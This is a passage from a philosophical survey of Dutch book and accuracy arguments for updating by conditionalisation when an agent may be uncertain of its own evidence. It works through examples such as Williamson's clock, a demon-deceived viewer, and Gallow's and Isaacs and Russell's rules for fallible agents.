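Pratt-Hartmann's agent meets both conditions in line 4, but it avoids the paradox because its language can't form κ. K and TK are operators, which attach to a sentence to make a longer one. If κ were the sentence ¬Kκ, it would contain itself as a proper part, which no finite sentence can do.

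A language that names its own sentences has no such protection. Suppose that each sentence has a number as its name and that "known" is a predicate of numbers. If the language also includes enough arithmetic, the diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence, with number n, that is provably equivalent to "the sentence with number n is not known". The same method produces π if the language has a symbol for credence.

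Campbell-Moore nevertheless recommends such languages, because operators limit what an agent can say about beliefs in general. With only the operator K, an agent can say that there is a lamp it knows to be on, but it can't say that the bookmaker knows something it does not, since that requires generalising over everything the bookmaker might know. The probability axioms also generalise over sentences, as in "all tautologies have probability 1". In ordinary speech, people can also refer to their own remarks by accident. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate, Smith, who says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. If Smith wins the election, his remark applies to itself.

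Some situations of this kind arise even without κ in the language. Suppose Alice's boss announces that he will promote her this afternoon if and only if she does not know at noon that he will. Let r be the proposition that he promotes her. The announcement is r ↔ ¬K₁r, an ordinary, already dated sentence in the operator language. An introspective agent can't know at noon that the announcement is true. If Alice knew r, she would know that she knew it, and could infer ¬r from the announcement. If she did not know r, she would know that too, and could infer r.

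An agent of Pratt-Hartmann's kind never forgets, so it can't have known that the announcement was true at any earlier time either. It can still conditionalise on the fact that the boss *made* the announcement. It may then have any credence below 1 that he will keep his word.

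## Checking that the agent can tell what it has learned

In Pratt-Hartmann's model, K obeys the axioms of the standard logical system S5, so the agent always knows whether it knows something. Philosophers call this ability positive introspection when it concerns what the agent knows, and negative introspection when it concerns what the agent doesn't know. The bookmaker relied on it when she acted on TKψ without knowing more than the agent. Agents outside the model may lack this ability.

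His version of the model for several times spells out the assumption by linking each world to the worlds that the agent couldn't rule out if it were there. These links must be symmetric and transitive. Symmetry means that if the agent can't rule out world v in world w, then it can't rule out w in v. Transitivity means that if it can't rule out v in w, and can't rule out u in v, then it can't rule out u in w. Many philosophers think that human knowledge violates both requirements.

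### Transparent and opaque evidence

Zendejas Medina calls evidence E transparent if the agent is certain beforehand that it will learn E if and only if E is true, and opaque otherwise. "The barometer has fallen" is transparent for an agent that is certain to read the barometer, but opaque for one that may forget to look. In the Monty Hall problem, "the prize is not behind door b" is opaque, but the contestant can replace it with "the host opened door b", which is transparent.

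Externalists about evidence deny that a rational agent can always tell what it has learned. They hold that it can learn E and still be uncertain of T(E), the proposition that E is its total evidence. Conditionalisation allows this, because conditionalising on E makes the agent certain of E and its consequences, which need not include T(E). Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, defines the opposing view, internalism, as the claim that whenever E is an agent's total evidence, E entails T(E).

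Other writers use "externalism" for a different claim. In *Externalism and the Value of Information*, Das defines evidence externalism as the view that an agent's evidence may include non-trivial propositions about the external world, and lists John McDowell, Timothy Williamson and Alvin Goldman as defenders. This view does not by itself imply that agents can be uncertain about their evidence, because an agent with an infallible barometer could have evidence about the weather and always know what that evidence was. Such uncertainty can arise when the agent might have the same experience without learning the same fact.

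### Reasons to doubt introspection

One traditional argument against positive introspection concerns an examinee who answers history questions correctly but thinks he is guessing. His answers come from lessons he has forgotten having. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) thinks the examinee may well know the answers without knowing that he knows them. But an internalist can deny that he knows them, so Williamson offers an argument that doesn't depend on such cases.

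Timothy Williamson imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock with a single hand and no markings. To put numbers on the example, suppose the hand can point only to whole minutes on a twelve-hour dial, and the viewer can rule out only positions more than five minutes from the true one. If the hand points to 4:00, the viewer knows that it is between 3:55 and 4:05. If it points to 4:01, they know only that it is between 3:56 and 4:06, so they don't know that it is between 3:55 and 4:05. When the hand points to 4:00, the viewer can't rule out that it points to 4:01, so they know that it is between 3:55 and 4:05 but don't know that they know this.

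Transitivity fails here because the viewer cannot rule out 4:05 when the hand is at 4:00, or 4:10 when it is at 4:05, but can rule out 4:10 when it is at 4:00. The viewer knows that the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if it is exactly at 4:00. If they began with equal credence in every position, the probability on their evidence that they know this is 1/11. With finer positions and the same eyesight, it can be as close to zero as we like. Williamson also considers viewers who are unsure how good their eyesight is. If they think their margin for error is as likely to be larger as smaller than it really is, this probability is still no more than 1/2. Better reasoning would not raise the probability, since the model already assumes that the viewer knows every logical consequence of what they know.

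Gallow derives the same conclusion from assumptions about the viewer's evidence. The strongest thing the viewer learns about the hand is that it lies within some interval, say one that ends at 4:05. They also have evidence that their eyesight is not sharp enough to place the end of the interval exactly where the hand is. So if the hand were at 4:05, they would not have learned that it was no later than 4:05. But they have learned this, and if positive introspection held, their evidence would include the fact that they have learned it. They could then rule out 4:05, so they would have learned something stronger than the interval, which contradicts the first assumption. Gallow thinks positive introspection is the least plausible of the three assumptions.

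Gallow argues against negative introspection with a case about memory. Someone has tampered with an agent's memory, so that it seems to remember that the barometer fell at noon when the barometer didn't fall. The agent has no evidence of the tampering, so for all it can tell, its memory is working normally and has preserved genuine evidence of a fall. It lacks that evidence but cannot tell that it does. An internalist could deny that memory normally preserves evidence, but Gallow replies that it would then be unclear when an agent should conditionalise on something it learned a minute ago.

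### The case for keeping introspection

Lewis intended his argument for a superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence. As Gallow reads him, Lewis thought that being ideally rational included running no such risk. Gallow objects that having more evidence doesn't make someone more rational. He borrows Lara Buchak's example of a man with an envelope that he knows contains evidence either that his wife has been faithful or that she has cheated. The man trusts her and leaves it closed. Perhaps he ought to open it, but as long as he doesn't, he is right not to change his credences. Likewise, a theory of rational updating should cover agents that can't tell exactly what they have learned, even if a better agent could.

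Lewis's subject is more useful as a specification for an artificial agent. Suppose a program looks at Williamson's clock through a camera whose reports are wrong by at most five minutes. When the camera reports 4:00, the program conditionalises on the fact that the camera reported 4:00. It can tell this report from every other report, and infers that the hand is between 3:55 and 4:05. Gallow's assumption about eyesight does not hold for this program, because the hand can be at 4:05 when the camera reports 4:00 and the program still knows that it is no later than 4:05. Positive introspection therefore causes no contradiction. But the program must be able to rely on its own records, because if someone has altered them, it is in the same position as the agent with the false memory.

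A third position is that introspection can fail, but rational agents never suspect that their own does. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow proposes this to explain why it seems irrational to believe something like "it will rain, but I shouldn't believe that it will". If the proposal also covers evidence that an agent has yet to receive, it would protect Lewis's argument. A learning scenario depends on what the agent thinks it might learn. If the agent was certain that its evidence would be transparent, the propositions it thinks it might learn would form a partition, even if its evidence turned out not to be transparent.

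### Seeing a hand

Zendejas Medina describes someone who is about to open their eyes. They may see a hand, have an experience exactly like seeing one because a demon is deceiving them, or have no such experience. Suppose an agent gives these possibilities credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

On the standard externalist account, which Zendejas Medina takes from Williamson, an agent that sees a real hand learns that there is a hand. A deceived agent can't learn this, because it isn't true, so it learns only that it has the experience of seeing one. If it conditionalises on having that experience, its credence in a real hand becomes 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In each case, the bookmaker then sells the agent a £1 ticket on a real hand, at a price in pounds equal to the agent's new credence.

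| What happens | Prior credence | What the agent learns | Price of the ticket | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 0.6 | There is a hand | £1.00 | £0.00 |
| Deception | 0.2 | It has the experience | £0.75 | −£0.75 |
| No experience | 0.2 | It has no such experience | £0.00 | £0.00 |

The agent loses 75p if it is deceived and never gains anything, so this is a weak Dutch book. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also sells the agent, beforehand, a ticket that pays 50p if it is deceived. The agent's credence in deception is 0.2, so it pays 10p. If it is deceived, it makes 40p on this ticket and loses 75p on the other, for a net loss of 35p. If it is not deceived, it loses the 10p it paid.

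Only the deceived agent's evidence is opaque. "I have the experience" is also true when there is a real hand, but then the agent learns more. After conditionalising, the deceived agent has credence 0.25 that the experience is all it has learned. Symmetry fails because a deceived agent can't rule out seeing a real hand, but an agent that sees one can rule out deception. Transitivity holds, so only negative introspection fails. The deceived agent has not learned that there is a hand, and it can't tell that it hasn't.

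An internalist would say that the agent learns the same thing in the first two rows, namely that it has the experience. Its credence in a real hand is then 0.75 in both, so it pays 75p for the ticket. It gains 25p if the hand is real and loses 75p if it is not. The expected gain and loss balance under its prior credences, since 0.6 × 25p = 0.2 × 75p. The externalist's agent never gains the 25p, because it pays the full £1 whenever there is a real hand.

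The agent's credences pass a test that protected Pettigrew's meteorologist from Dutch books. They are a weighted average of the credences it might have later, with 80% of the weight on those it has if deceived and 20% on those it has after no experience. But the meteorologist could adopt either of her permitted responses wherever the hurricane had struck. The agent would gain only if it had credence 0.75 while looking at a real hand, which never happens.

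### Whether the bookmaker has an unfair advantage

Let E be the proposition that the agent has the experience. The bookmaker sells the ticket for 75p only when the agent is deceived, which is exactly when T(E) is true. The agent does not know T(E), so the book would be unfair if the bookmaker had to know it.

Gallow's reply about overlapping evidence applies here too: the bookmaker needs only a disposition to make the right offer when T(E) is true, and it need be no more finely attuned than the agent's own disposition to update. Gallow needs some such limit, because a bookmaker who happened to sell tickets on rain only before dry evenings could take money from anyone, even customers whose credences were faultless. Her offers would be more finely attuned than her customers' prices, which do not depend on whether the evening will be dry. The agent's price for a bet on a real hand does depend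 on whether the agent is deceived, so the bookmaker's offers may depend on this too.

In this example, the bookmaker can have the same disposition in every case. Before the agent opens its eyes, she can offer to sell it a £1 ticket on a real hand at whatever price it considers fair once its eyes are open. This offer produces every row of the table, and she can make it without knowing what the agent will learn.

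A more serious problem is that the agent could learn from the sale that it is deceived. In the barometer book, the agent learns nothing new from the noon offer, because it has already read the barometer. Here, an agent that knows its own updating plan and notices that it has quoted 75p can infer that it is deceived, since it would otherwise have quoted £1 or nothing. It would then no longer want the ticket. If the bookmaker instead made an offer only when T(E) was true, an agent that knew this strategy could infer the deception from the offer. The book works if, for example, a machine reads the agent's price and completes the sale before the agent can notice the price. So Gallow can answer the charge that the bookmaker has better information, but only if the agent is uncertain about its own credences as well as its evidence. A later section discusses whether the Dutch book argument can allow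 for that uncertainty.

The clock example supports the same conclusion. When the hand is at 4:00, the viewer has credence 1/11 in each of eleven positions, so they will pay about 91p for a £1 ticket on "the hand is not at 4:00". A bookmaker who always sells a ticket against the true position takes about 91p from them every time. A machine with access to the viewer's credences could choose this ticket without looking at the clock, because the true position is always in the middle of those the viewer can't rule out. A viewer who had the same access, and knew how their eyesight worked, could find the middle position and tell the exact time.

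Even if the book is fair, it may not show that the deceived agent has responded badly to its evidence. Before opening its eyes, the agent can calculate that the later sale will cost it 0.2 × 75p = 15p on average, which is a reason to want a different plan. Once deceived, it knows only that it has the experience, and 75p is the fair price given that knowledge. *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* (Horowitz 2025) argues that conditionalisation looks bad by the standards we naturally apply to plans, but that being disposed to conditionalise is good. If so, the expected loss of 15p counts against planning to conditionalise, and we would need a further argument to show that it counts against the disposition.

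### How general the conflict is

Das argued in a 2018 talk to the Jowett Society and a 2022 article that the Dutch book argument conflicts with evidence externalism in general. He identifies two constraints on updating plans, transparency and reflectiveness. Roughly, an agent that follows a transparent plan is certain of exactly what its evidence is. An agent that follows a reflective plan can't conduct a biased inquiry, one that it knows in advance is guaranteed to raise its credence in some proposition. Das proves that a plan is immune to diachronic Dutch books, including weak ones, if and only if it satisfies both constraints.

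Transparency is necessary because a bookmaker can exploit an agent that lacks it. Suppose an agent will have credence r < 1 in T(E) when T(E) is true. Whenever T(E) is true, the bookmaker sells the agent a £1 ticket on "E is not my total evidence" for £(1 − r), and otherwise she does nothing. The ticket is worthless whenever she sells it. The deceived agent has credence 0.25 in T(E), so it pays 75p, the same amount it paid for the ticket on a real hand. This general method relies on offers that depend on T(E), so anyone who rejects Gallow's defence of such offers can also reject the transparency requirement.

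The Monty Hall contestant who sees no reason to switch violates reflectiveness, because he knows beforehand that his credence in his first guess will rise. In the hand example, looking may raise the agent's credence in a real hand to 1 or 0.75, or lower it to 0. Conditionalising exposes this agent to a Dutch book because it violates transparency.

Das shows that externalists must accept that in some possible situations, conditionalisation violates at least one of the constraints. He thinks this casts doubt on using Dutch books to justify updating plans. Someone with more confidence in Dutch books could conclude instead that externalism is false. Zendejas Medina describes a dilemma for externalists. If all evidence is transparent, the argument supports conditionalisation, but an agent that conditionalises on transparent evidence is always certain what its evidence is. If some evidence is opaque,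 the argument supports conditioning on T(E), which also makes the agent certain what its evidence is. Either way, externalism is false. Zendejas Medina finds it implausible that a theorem about updating could settle whether perception can leave us uncertain about our evidence, and attributes the result to an assumption about when agents must carry out their plans.

An agent can learn something to which it had given credence zero, such as the exact air pressure. Meehan and Zhang point out in *Kolmogorov Conditionalizers Can Be Dutch Booked* (2020) that in some situations, such an agent can meet Kolmogorov's requirement that its planned credences average out to its present ones and still plan to give credence zero to whatever evidence it learns.

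This is possible because the theory requires the averages to be correct only over certain collections of readings. Suppose these are the countable collections, including single readings, and their complements. If the agent spreads its credence smoothly over a range of pressures, it gives every countable collection credence 0 and every complement credence 1. The averages are then correct even if the agent never changes any of its credences. But whatever reading it gets, this agent will still have credence 0 in that reading, and will give away a £1 ticket on it for nothing. The bookmaker takes the ticket and collects £1. She needs no special disposition to do this, because she and the agent both see the reading.

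Meehan and Zhang's general result, given in their paper's subtitle, is that agents following Kolmogorov's rule can be Dutch booked "if and only if they are evidentially uncertain". They propose a revised rule, Kolmogorov–Blackwell conditionalisation, which excludes plans like the one just described, and prove a Dutch book theorem and a converse theorem for it. Rescorla's theorem on false evidence covers a different case, since his agents are certain of what they take themselves to have learned.

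The agent with the pressure reading doubts the proposition it has learned, while the deceived agent is certain that it has the experience and doubts only whether it has learned anything more. These two kinds of doubt coincide when the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive, as exact readings are, because an agent that doubts its reading also doubts which reading it got. But if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, an agent can be certain of everything it has learned and still not know what its total evidence is.

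## Choosing an update rule when the agent cannot tell what it has learned

In the hand example, the deceived agent paid 75p for a worthless ticket. It had conditionalised on having the experience of seeing a hand, and it could not tell that this was all it had learned. An agent that might face this situation can adopt a different rule, or keep conditionalisation if the loss turns out not to matter. We can compare these options on the same three cases, to which the agent assigns prior credences of 0.6 (a real hand), 0.2 (deception) and 0.2 (no experience). Let HAND be the proposition that the agent is seeing a real hand, and EXP the proposition that it has the experience of seeing one.

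### Conditioning on T(E)

Auto-epistemic conditionalisation removes the loss. If the hand is real, the agent conditions on T(HAND), the proposition that HAND is all it has learned, and becomes certain that the hand is real. If a demon is deceiving it, the agent conditions on T(EXP), which is true only in the deception case, so its credence in a real hand falls to 0 and it will pay nothing for the ticket. The T(E) propositions form a partition, so no bookmaker can make even a weak Dutch book against this agent.

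The drawback of conditioning on T(EXP) is that the deceived agent becomes certain that a demon is deceiving it, although everything looks to it just as it would if the hand were real. In this example the rule coincides with the omniscience plan, which is to be certain of whatever is true. That plan is perfectly accurate and safe from bookmakers, but failing to carry it out is not in itself irrational. Greaves and Wallace exclude it from their accuracy argument because it would require agents to respond to information they do not have. Zendejas Medina points out that conditioning on T(EXP) requires the same of the deceived agent, which has learned nothing that distinguishes deception from a real hand.

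Gallow's objection to the rule also applies here. If it is rational for the deceived agent to be certain of T(EXP), EXP was not its total evidence. He suggests that Hild and Schoenfield, who defend the rule, use "evidence" to mean what experience teaches, not what experience makes it rational to be certain of. On that reading the rule is consistent, because the propositions a rational agent might become certain of never overlap, even if the propositions experience might teach do. But the rule does not help an externalist who thinks the deceived agent should be certain of EXP and nothing stronger.

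### Accepting the loss

An externalist can instead keep conditionalisation and deny that losing money to a bookmaker shows irrationality. On Williamson's view, an agent that sees a real hand knows that there is a hand and may be certain of it. The disposition that makes the agent certain may serve it badly when a demon deceives it. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, writes that someone with this view would not count that against the agent's certainty when the hand is real.

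The agent also has a problem that does not depend on betting. Before it opens its eyes, it expects that looking will make it more confident of a real hand. Its present credence in a real hand is 0.6, but the average of its possible later credences is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.75.

Gallow borrows an example from Salow to show how far an agent could take this. Someone with credence 1/3 that they are popular asks a friend, who knows the truth, to hide a ball under one of three cups. The friend uses cup 2 if the person is popular, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then lifts an empty cup other than cup 2. This is the Monty Hall problem with cup 2 as the contestant's guess. Whichever cup the friend lifts, a person who conditionalises only on the ball not being under it will raise their credence that they are popular to 1/2. By repeating the procedure,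 they can become almost certain that they are popular.

Gallow insists that this is self-delusion and not rational inquiry. An externalist could reply that the person should conditionalise on which cup they saw the friend lift. But an externalist who thinks evidence about the cups can overlap in other cases needs a reason why it can't overlap here. Gallow doubts there is one, because the person learns nothing new about their own mind from a promise never to lift cup 2.

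In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) discusses an agent whose earlier evidence supported a belief that its later evidence no longer supports. He argues that the agent should keep the belief. Among his reasons are that dropping it would expose the agent to simple Dutch books and would let it manipulate its evidence to become more confident of things it would like to be true.

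Keeping conditionalisation therefore requires some positive argument for it. Meehan and Zhang offer one in *Bayes Is Back* (2025), which evaluates a rule by its total expected accuracy across all learning situations, including those with opaque evidence, instead of one situation at a time. Conditionalisation does best among the rules that are "globally evidentially constant", which means, roughly, that they respond to the same evidence in the same way in every situation. Auto-epistemic conditionalisation isn't constant in this sense. It responds to EXP with credence 0 in a real hand if the agent would have learned HAND from a real one, but with credence 0.75 if the agent would have learned only EXP in both cases. Anyone persuaded by Gallow's three listeners will say that a rule ought to vary in this way, so for them the argument is circular.

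### Which plans the agent must carry out

Zendejas Medina defends conditionalisation by questioning a premise that the Dutch book and accuracy arguments share. Both arguments identify the plan that is best before the agent learns anything. To conclude that the agent should update in that way, they also need a principle about carrying out plans. There are two candidates:

- The E-principle: an agent that learns E must carry out what was beforehand its best plan for E.
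- The T(E)-principle: an agent that learns E must carry out what was beforehand its best plan for T(E).

The two principles agree when E is transparent, so few people noticed the choice between them. They disagree in the deception case, where the agent's best plan for EXP is to have credence 0.75 in a real hand, while its best plan for T(EXP) is to have credence 0. Zendejas Medina's poker example supports the E-principle. A player who plans to raise on the best hand need not raise without knowing that the hand is the best. Similarly, the deceived agent has learned EXP but not T(EXP), so it need not follow the plan for T(EXP).

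He derives the E-principle from two further principles, Irrelevance and Implementation. Under Irrelevance, an agent's preferences among plans for p stay the same if what it learns does not rule out any case in which p is true. Under Implementation, an agent carries out a plan for p if its evidence entails p and it prefers that plan to every other plan for p that it could carry out. Learning E does not rule out any case in which E is true, so by Irrelevance the agent still prefers the plan for E that it preferred before. Its evidence entails E, so by Implementation it carries out that plan.

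The same derivation fails for T(EXP) at the second step. If the agent learns only truths, learning EXP rules out no case in which T(EXP) is true, so the agent's preferences among plans for T(EXP) stay the same. But EXP does not entail T(EXP), so Implementation does not apply.

Zendejas Medina admits that he has no argument against a general doubt that rational agents must stick to their plans, and he relies on examples. Suppose you decide in the evening that a raincoat would be better than an umbrella if it rains. In the morning you learn that it is raining, and you take the umbrella, giving the rain as your reason for changing your mind. That makes no sense, because your plan already took the rain into account. But you can reasonably change your mind if you learn more than the plan's condition. For example, someone who planned to sell a lottery ticket if offered $100 can reconsider on learning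 that the ticket has won.

Zendejas Medina uses the E-principle to give a new argument for conditionalisation, which we can illustrate with an agent that would have credence 0.6 in a real hand after learning EXP. Before opening its eyes, the agent considers whether to buy, if EXP is true, a ticket that costs 60p and pays £1 if the hand is real. Its credence in a real hand given EXP is 0.75, so buying has an expected gain of 15p and the agent strictly prefers to buy. By the E-principle, it must therefore buy if it learns EXP. But 60p would then be exactly its fair price, so its new credences would permit it to decline. A similar conflict arises for any credence other than 0.75, including the auto-epistemic credence of 0. He also gives an accuracy version, in which the best credence to plan for EXP is the one with the highest expected accuracy given EXP. Neither version requires the evidence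 to be transparent.

The betting loss remains, because the agent has the same credences as any other conditionaliser and still pays 75p when a demon deceives it. Buying at that price seems to break even as a plan for EXP, but when the hand is real, the agent carries out its plan for HAND instead. So Zendejas Medina shows only that the expected loss of 15p does not prove the agent irrational. He maintains that the agent is still doing what is best from its own perspective. Its evidence is part of that perspective, so an agent that is unsure of its evidence will also be unsure what is best from it.

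Horowitz thinks this is a strange way to evaluate a *plan*. We naturally judge plans by the results we expect when we carry them out, and the agent carries out its plan for EXP only in the deception case, where 0.75 is a poor credence. Judging plans by their results also causes trouble when the facts depend on what we believe. In Horowitz's example, a friend will choose a red salamander if you believe she has chosen a red one, a spotted one if you believe she has chosen a spotted one, and by coin toss if you are undecided. Once you learn that her new pet is a salamander, credence 1/2 in each colour seems rational, but a plan to become certain that it is red would make you perfectly accurate.

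Treating conditionalisation as a disposition avoids these problems, because we can judge from outside whether a person responds coherently to what they have learned, without crediting them for responding to facts they have not learned. Horowitz thinks much of Zendejas Medina's view is right when restated in these terms, but disagrees that agents always prefer beforehand to conditionalise. For example, before the agent in the hand example opens its eyes, it would pay up to 15p to become an agent that conditions on T(E).

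### Planning for one's own mistakes

Gallow looks for a rule that an agent can adopt beforehand without assuming it will follow the rule correctly. He imagines you in a room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen will show a number from 1 to 4, and you will try to press the button with that number. Each button sets your credences, which appear on a display outside the room, where you can't see them. Your hands shake, so you sometimes press a neighbouring button without noticing. Before you start, you decide what credences each button should give you.

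If your hands were steady, button 2 should make you certain that the screen showed 2, as auto-epistemic conditionalisation requires. If your hands shake, setting button 2 this way would sometimes make you certain of something false. Gallow counts a plan as available only if it responds to what experience teaches and you can control the result. You can decide what each button does, but not which one you will press. An available plan therefore fixes the credences that go with each response, and takes as given how likely each response is in each case.

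The best such plan follows from this. Let U(E) be the proposition that the agent responds with the credences it planned for E. Those credences will be its credences exactly when U(E) is true, so it should choose them to be as accurate as possible across the cases where U(E) is true. Gallow proves that, for a large class of strictly proper scores, the best choice is

p_E(H) = the sum, over every F that experience might teach, of p(H|T(F)) × p(T(F)|U(E)).

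To apply the rule to the hand example, we need to know how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose it always responds correctly to a real hand and to having no experience, but when a demon deceives it, half the time it responds as it planned to for a real hand.

| What happens | Agent's response | Prior credence | New credence in a real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | As planned for HAND | 0.6 | 6/7 |
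| Deception | As planned for HAND | 0.1 | 6/7 |
| Deception | As planned for EXP | 0.1 | 0 |
| No experience | As planned for no experience | 0.2 | 0 |

The agent has a total credence of 0.7 that it will give the response planned for HAND, of which 0.6 belongs to the case with a real hand, so the best credence in a real hand for that response is 6/7. The next table compares this plan with three others, penalising the agent's credence in a real hand by its squared distance from the truth.

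| Credences planned for HAND and for EXP | Expected penalty without mistakes | Expected penalty with these mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (auto-epistemic) | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1 and 0.75 (conditionalisation) | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 (ignoring the difference) | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 6/7 and 0 (Gallow's rule) | 0.012 | 0.086 |

Once we account for the agent's mistakes about what it has learned, the plan to conditionalise does worst of the four plans. The agent would do better to update the same way whether the hand is real or a deception.

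A bookmaker who sells Gallow's agent a ticket that pays £1 if the hand is real, at the price the agent considers fair, makes nothing on average. After the response planned for HAND, the agent pays about 86p. It gains 14p if the hand is real, which has prior credence 0.6, and loses 86p if it is not, which has prior credence 0.1, so the expected gain and loss balance. Gallow proves more generally that his rule satisfies Reflection, so the agent can't use it to delude itself with balls and cups.

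However, the rule does not protect the agent on every ticket. After the response planned for EXP, the agent is certain that a demon is deceiving it. But deceived agents respond in that way only half the time, and the rule does not change that conditional credence, so the agent has credence 1/2 that it has responded in some other way. A bookmaker who knows the agent's credences can sell it a worthless £1 ticket on that proposition for 50p. After the response planned for HAND, she can sell it a similar ticket for about 7p. This is possible because, by the theorem that Das presented to the Jowett Society, immunity requires a plan to be transparent as well as reflective, and Gallow's rule secures only reflectiveness. The next section considers whether such tickets are fair to an agent that does not know its own credences.

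Gallow's rule leads to an externalist picture of evidence without assuming one. Suppose a clock hand can point to one of four positions, and the agent learns the exact position from experience but responds correctly only 80% of the time, erring by one position in each direction 10% of the time. After making the response planned for position 2, it has credence 0.8 in position 2 and 0.1 in each neighbour, and is certain only that the hand is not at 4. The four propositions it might become certain of overlap, even though the four propositions it might learn are mutually exclusive.

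Sometimes the agent does not become certain of anything new. Someone looking at a cloth in dim light may follow their plan for blue 70% of the time when the cloth is blue, 20% when it is violet and 10% when it is green. If the three colours were equally likely beforehand, their credences after following that plan will be 0.7 in blue, 0.2 in violet and 0.1 in green. Jeffrey's rule gives these credences if we supply them as inputs, while Gallow's rule derives them from the person's error rates.

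If the agent is certain to make no mistakes, the rule reduces to auto-epistemic conditionalisation. Zendejas Medina therefore considers it a rule for less than ideal agents. He thinks that even an agent certain to carry out its plans correctly could be unsure whether it was seeing a real hand, because its evidence did not settle the matter. Gallow himself says he has no advice for an agent that might end up with credences that it had not planned for any case.

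### Updating without evidence

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) offer advice to an agent that cannot tell what it has learned. They let the agent plan to follow any rule that assigns credences to states of the world, even the rule of being certain of the truth, without first listing the propositions that experience might teach. They evaluate a rule by how accurate the agent's credences will be if the agent *tries* to follow it.

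In their simplest model, the agent guesses which state it is in and adopts the credences it planned for that state. The best credences to plan for a state are the probabilities of each possible state, given that the agent guesses the state being planned for. In one of their examples, someone waiting in a café for an old friend thinks the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. They always recognise the friend, but they mistake the stranger for the friend half the time. The best plan is to have credence 2/3 that it is the friend after guessing that it is the friend, and to be certain that it is the stranger after guessing that it is the stranger. The hand example has the same structure, and the model gives the same credences as Gallow's rule, 6/7 and 0.

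On the usual externalist account, the agent can rule out deception when it sees a real hand, but can't rule out a real hand when a demon deceives it. The best plan reverses this. Schwarz observes that although examples like these come from externalists, the result goes against Williamson's outlook, because it weighs the friend and stranger cases only by their prior probabilities. An externalist might prefer a theory on which the best disposition depends on who is actually at the door, but Isaacs and Russell don't consider such theories.

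Conditionalisation is sometimes the best plan. In Isaacs and Russell's version of Williamson's clock, the hand has twelve positions and the agent's guess is equally likely to be the true position or either of its neighbours. The best plan for a guess of 2 is to conditionalise on the hand being at 1, 2 or 3. Schwarz finds this surprising, because the rule that Isaacs and Russell prove to be the best looks more like Gallow's. The two rules agree here because a guess of 2 is equally likely to come from each of the three positions. With the error rates in Gallow's clock, the best plan for a guess of 2 would give position 2 a credence of 0.8, which would not match conditionalising on any set of positions.

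This approach also covers errors other than responding correctly to the wrong evidence. Suppose someone is so anxious about a brother's application to music school that any credence they aim for turns into 0, 1/2 or 1. The brother has just won a competition whose winners get in 90% of the time. If we score credences by their squared distance from the truth, certainty that he will get in has an expected penalty of 0.1 and a credence of 1/2 has a penalty of 0.25, so they should aim for certainty. Under a logarithmic score, certainty in a falsehood is infinitely bad, so they should aim for 1/2. In the earlier examples, the recommendation was the same under every strictly proper score.

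Schwarz would separate two kinds of norm here. One concerns which of the three possible credences would serve this person best, and the other concerns which credence they ought to have. All three are wrong by the second norm, because the person ought to have the credence their evidence supports. An imperfect sensor, by contrast, does not make an agent irrational. Schwarz also doubts that every way of updating amounts to guessing a state and applying a rule to the guess. The proofs show only that a plan is the best of those the model includes.

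### Whether a fallible agent should ever plan to conditionalise

Isaacs and Russell prove that their guessing agent should plan to conditionalise on the members of a partition exactly when two conditions hold. Its guess must always fall in the same member as the actual state, and within each member, the actual state must not affect how likely each guess is. An agent that responds to real hands and deceptions in the same way meets both conditions for the partition of EXP and its negation, so it should have credence 0.75 in a real hand in both cases, as internalists recommend. The externalist's combination of credences 1 and 0.75 is never the best plan for an agent that responds to the two cases even slightly differently. A credence of 0.75 is best for a response only if that response is equally likely in both cases.

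Schultheis's *Accurate Updating* reaches a similarly negative conclusion by a different argument. Schoenfield proved that following auto-epistemic conditionalisation maximises expected accuracy, and Zendejas Medina credits Bronfman with a similar conclusion in 2014. Schultheis replies that it does not follow that agents should *adopt* this rule, because an externalist expects them to misidentify their evidence. Suppose an agent adopts a variant, conditioning on the proposition that E is its evidence and that it has identified its evidence correctly. If it is certain to identify its evidence correctly, it expects the variant to be more accurate than conditionalisation. Expected accuracy changes continuously with the chance of a mistake, so the variant is still better when that chance is small enough.

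In the hand example, suppose the agent always identifies its evidence correctly when a demon deceives it, but has probability r of taking its evidence to be only EXP when it sees a real hand. With squared distance as the penalty, the variant has an expected penalty of 0.6r, because each mistake makes the agent certain that no real hand is there. Conditionalisation has an expected penalty of 0.0375r + 0.1125, so the variant is better if r is below 1/5. If r is above 1/5, conditionalisation is better than the variant, but Gallow's rule is better than both unless r is 1, when it agrees with conditionalisation.

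Schultheis also objects to rules on which an agent conditions on its own guess about its evidence. An agent that can misidentify its evidence can presumably misidentify its guess too. In Gallow's model, however, the agent does not need to recognise its response. It decides beforehand which credences go with each response, and if it slips in carrying out one response, that counts as giving a different one. The agent still needs good estimates of its error rates when it makes the plan.

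### Reasons for choosing each rule

Auto-epistemic conditionalisation suits an agent that can work out T(E) from the information it has. A program with a complete and trustworthy record of its inputs can do this, and so can the Monty Hall contestant. The rule has no hidden drawback for these agents, because they can recognise that the proposition they condition on is true.

Anyone who keeps ordinary conditionalisation for agents that can't tell what they have learned must be more confident that seeing a hand can justify certainty about the hand than that exploitable agents are irrational. Zendejas Medina's defence will appeal to those who think rationality means fitting later choices to earlier plans, and who are willing to plan for a case without asking when they will carry out the plan. Horowitz's will appeal to those who prefer to judge an agent's responses from outside, but neither defence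 helps an agent that only wants to avoid the loss.

Gallow's rule suits an agent, or its designer, that can estimate how often each response will be a mistake. It gives the agent only 6/7 credence in a hand that is really there, which externalists will consider too sceptical. Isaacs and Russell compare choosing an update rule to designing a robot from imperfect parts. Their approach is better if those parts can fail in ways that Gallow's model leaves out. How much the choice matters depends on how often the agent errs. If a deceived agent gave the response planned for a real hand only once in a hundred times, Gallow's rule would set its credence in a hand after that response at about 0.997, almost the same as the auto-epistemic credence of 1.

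## Whether the argument also demands knowledge of one's own credences

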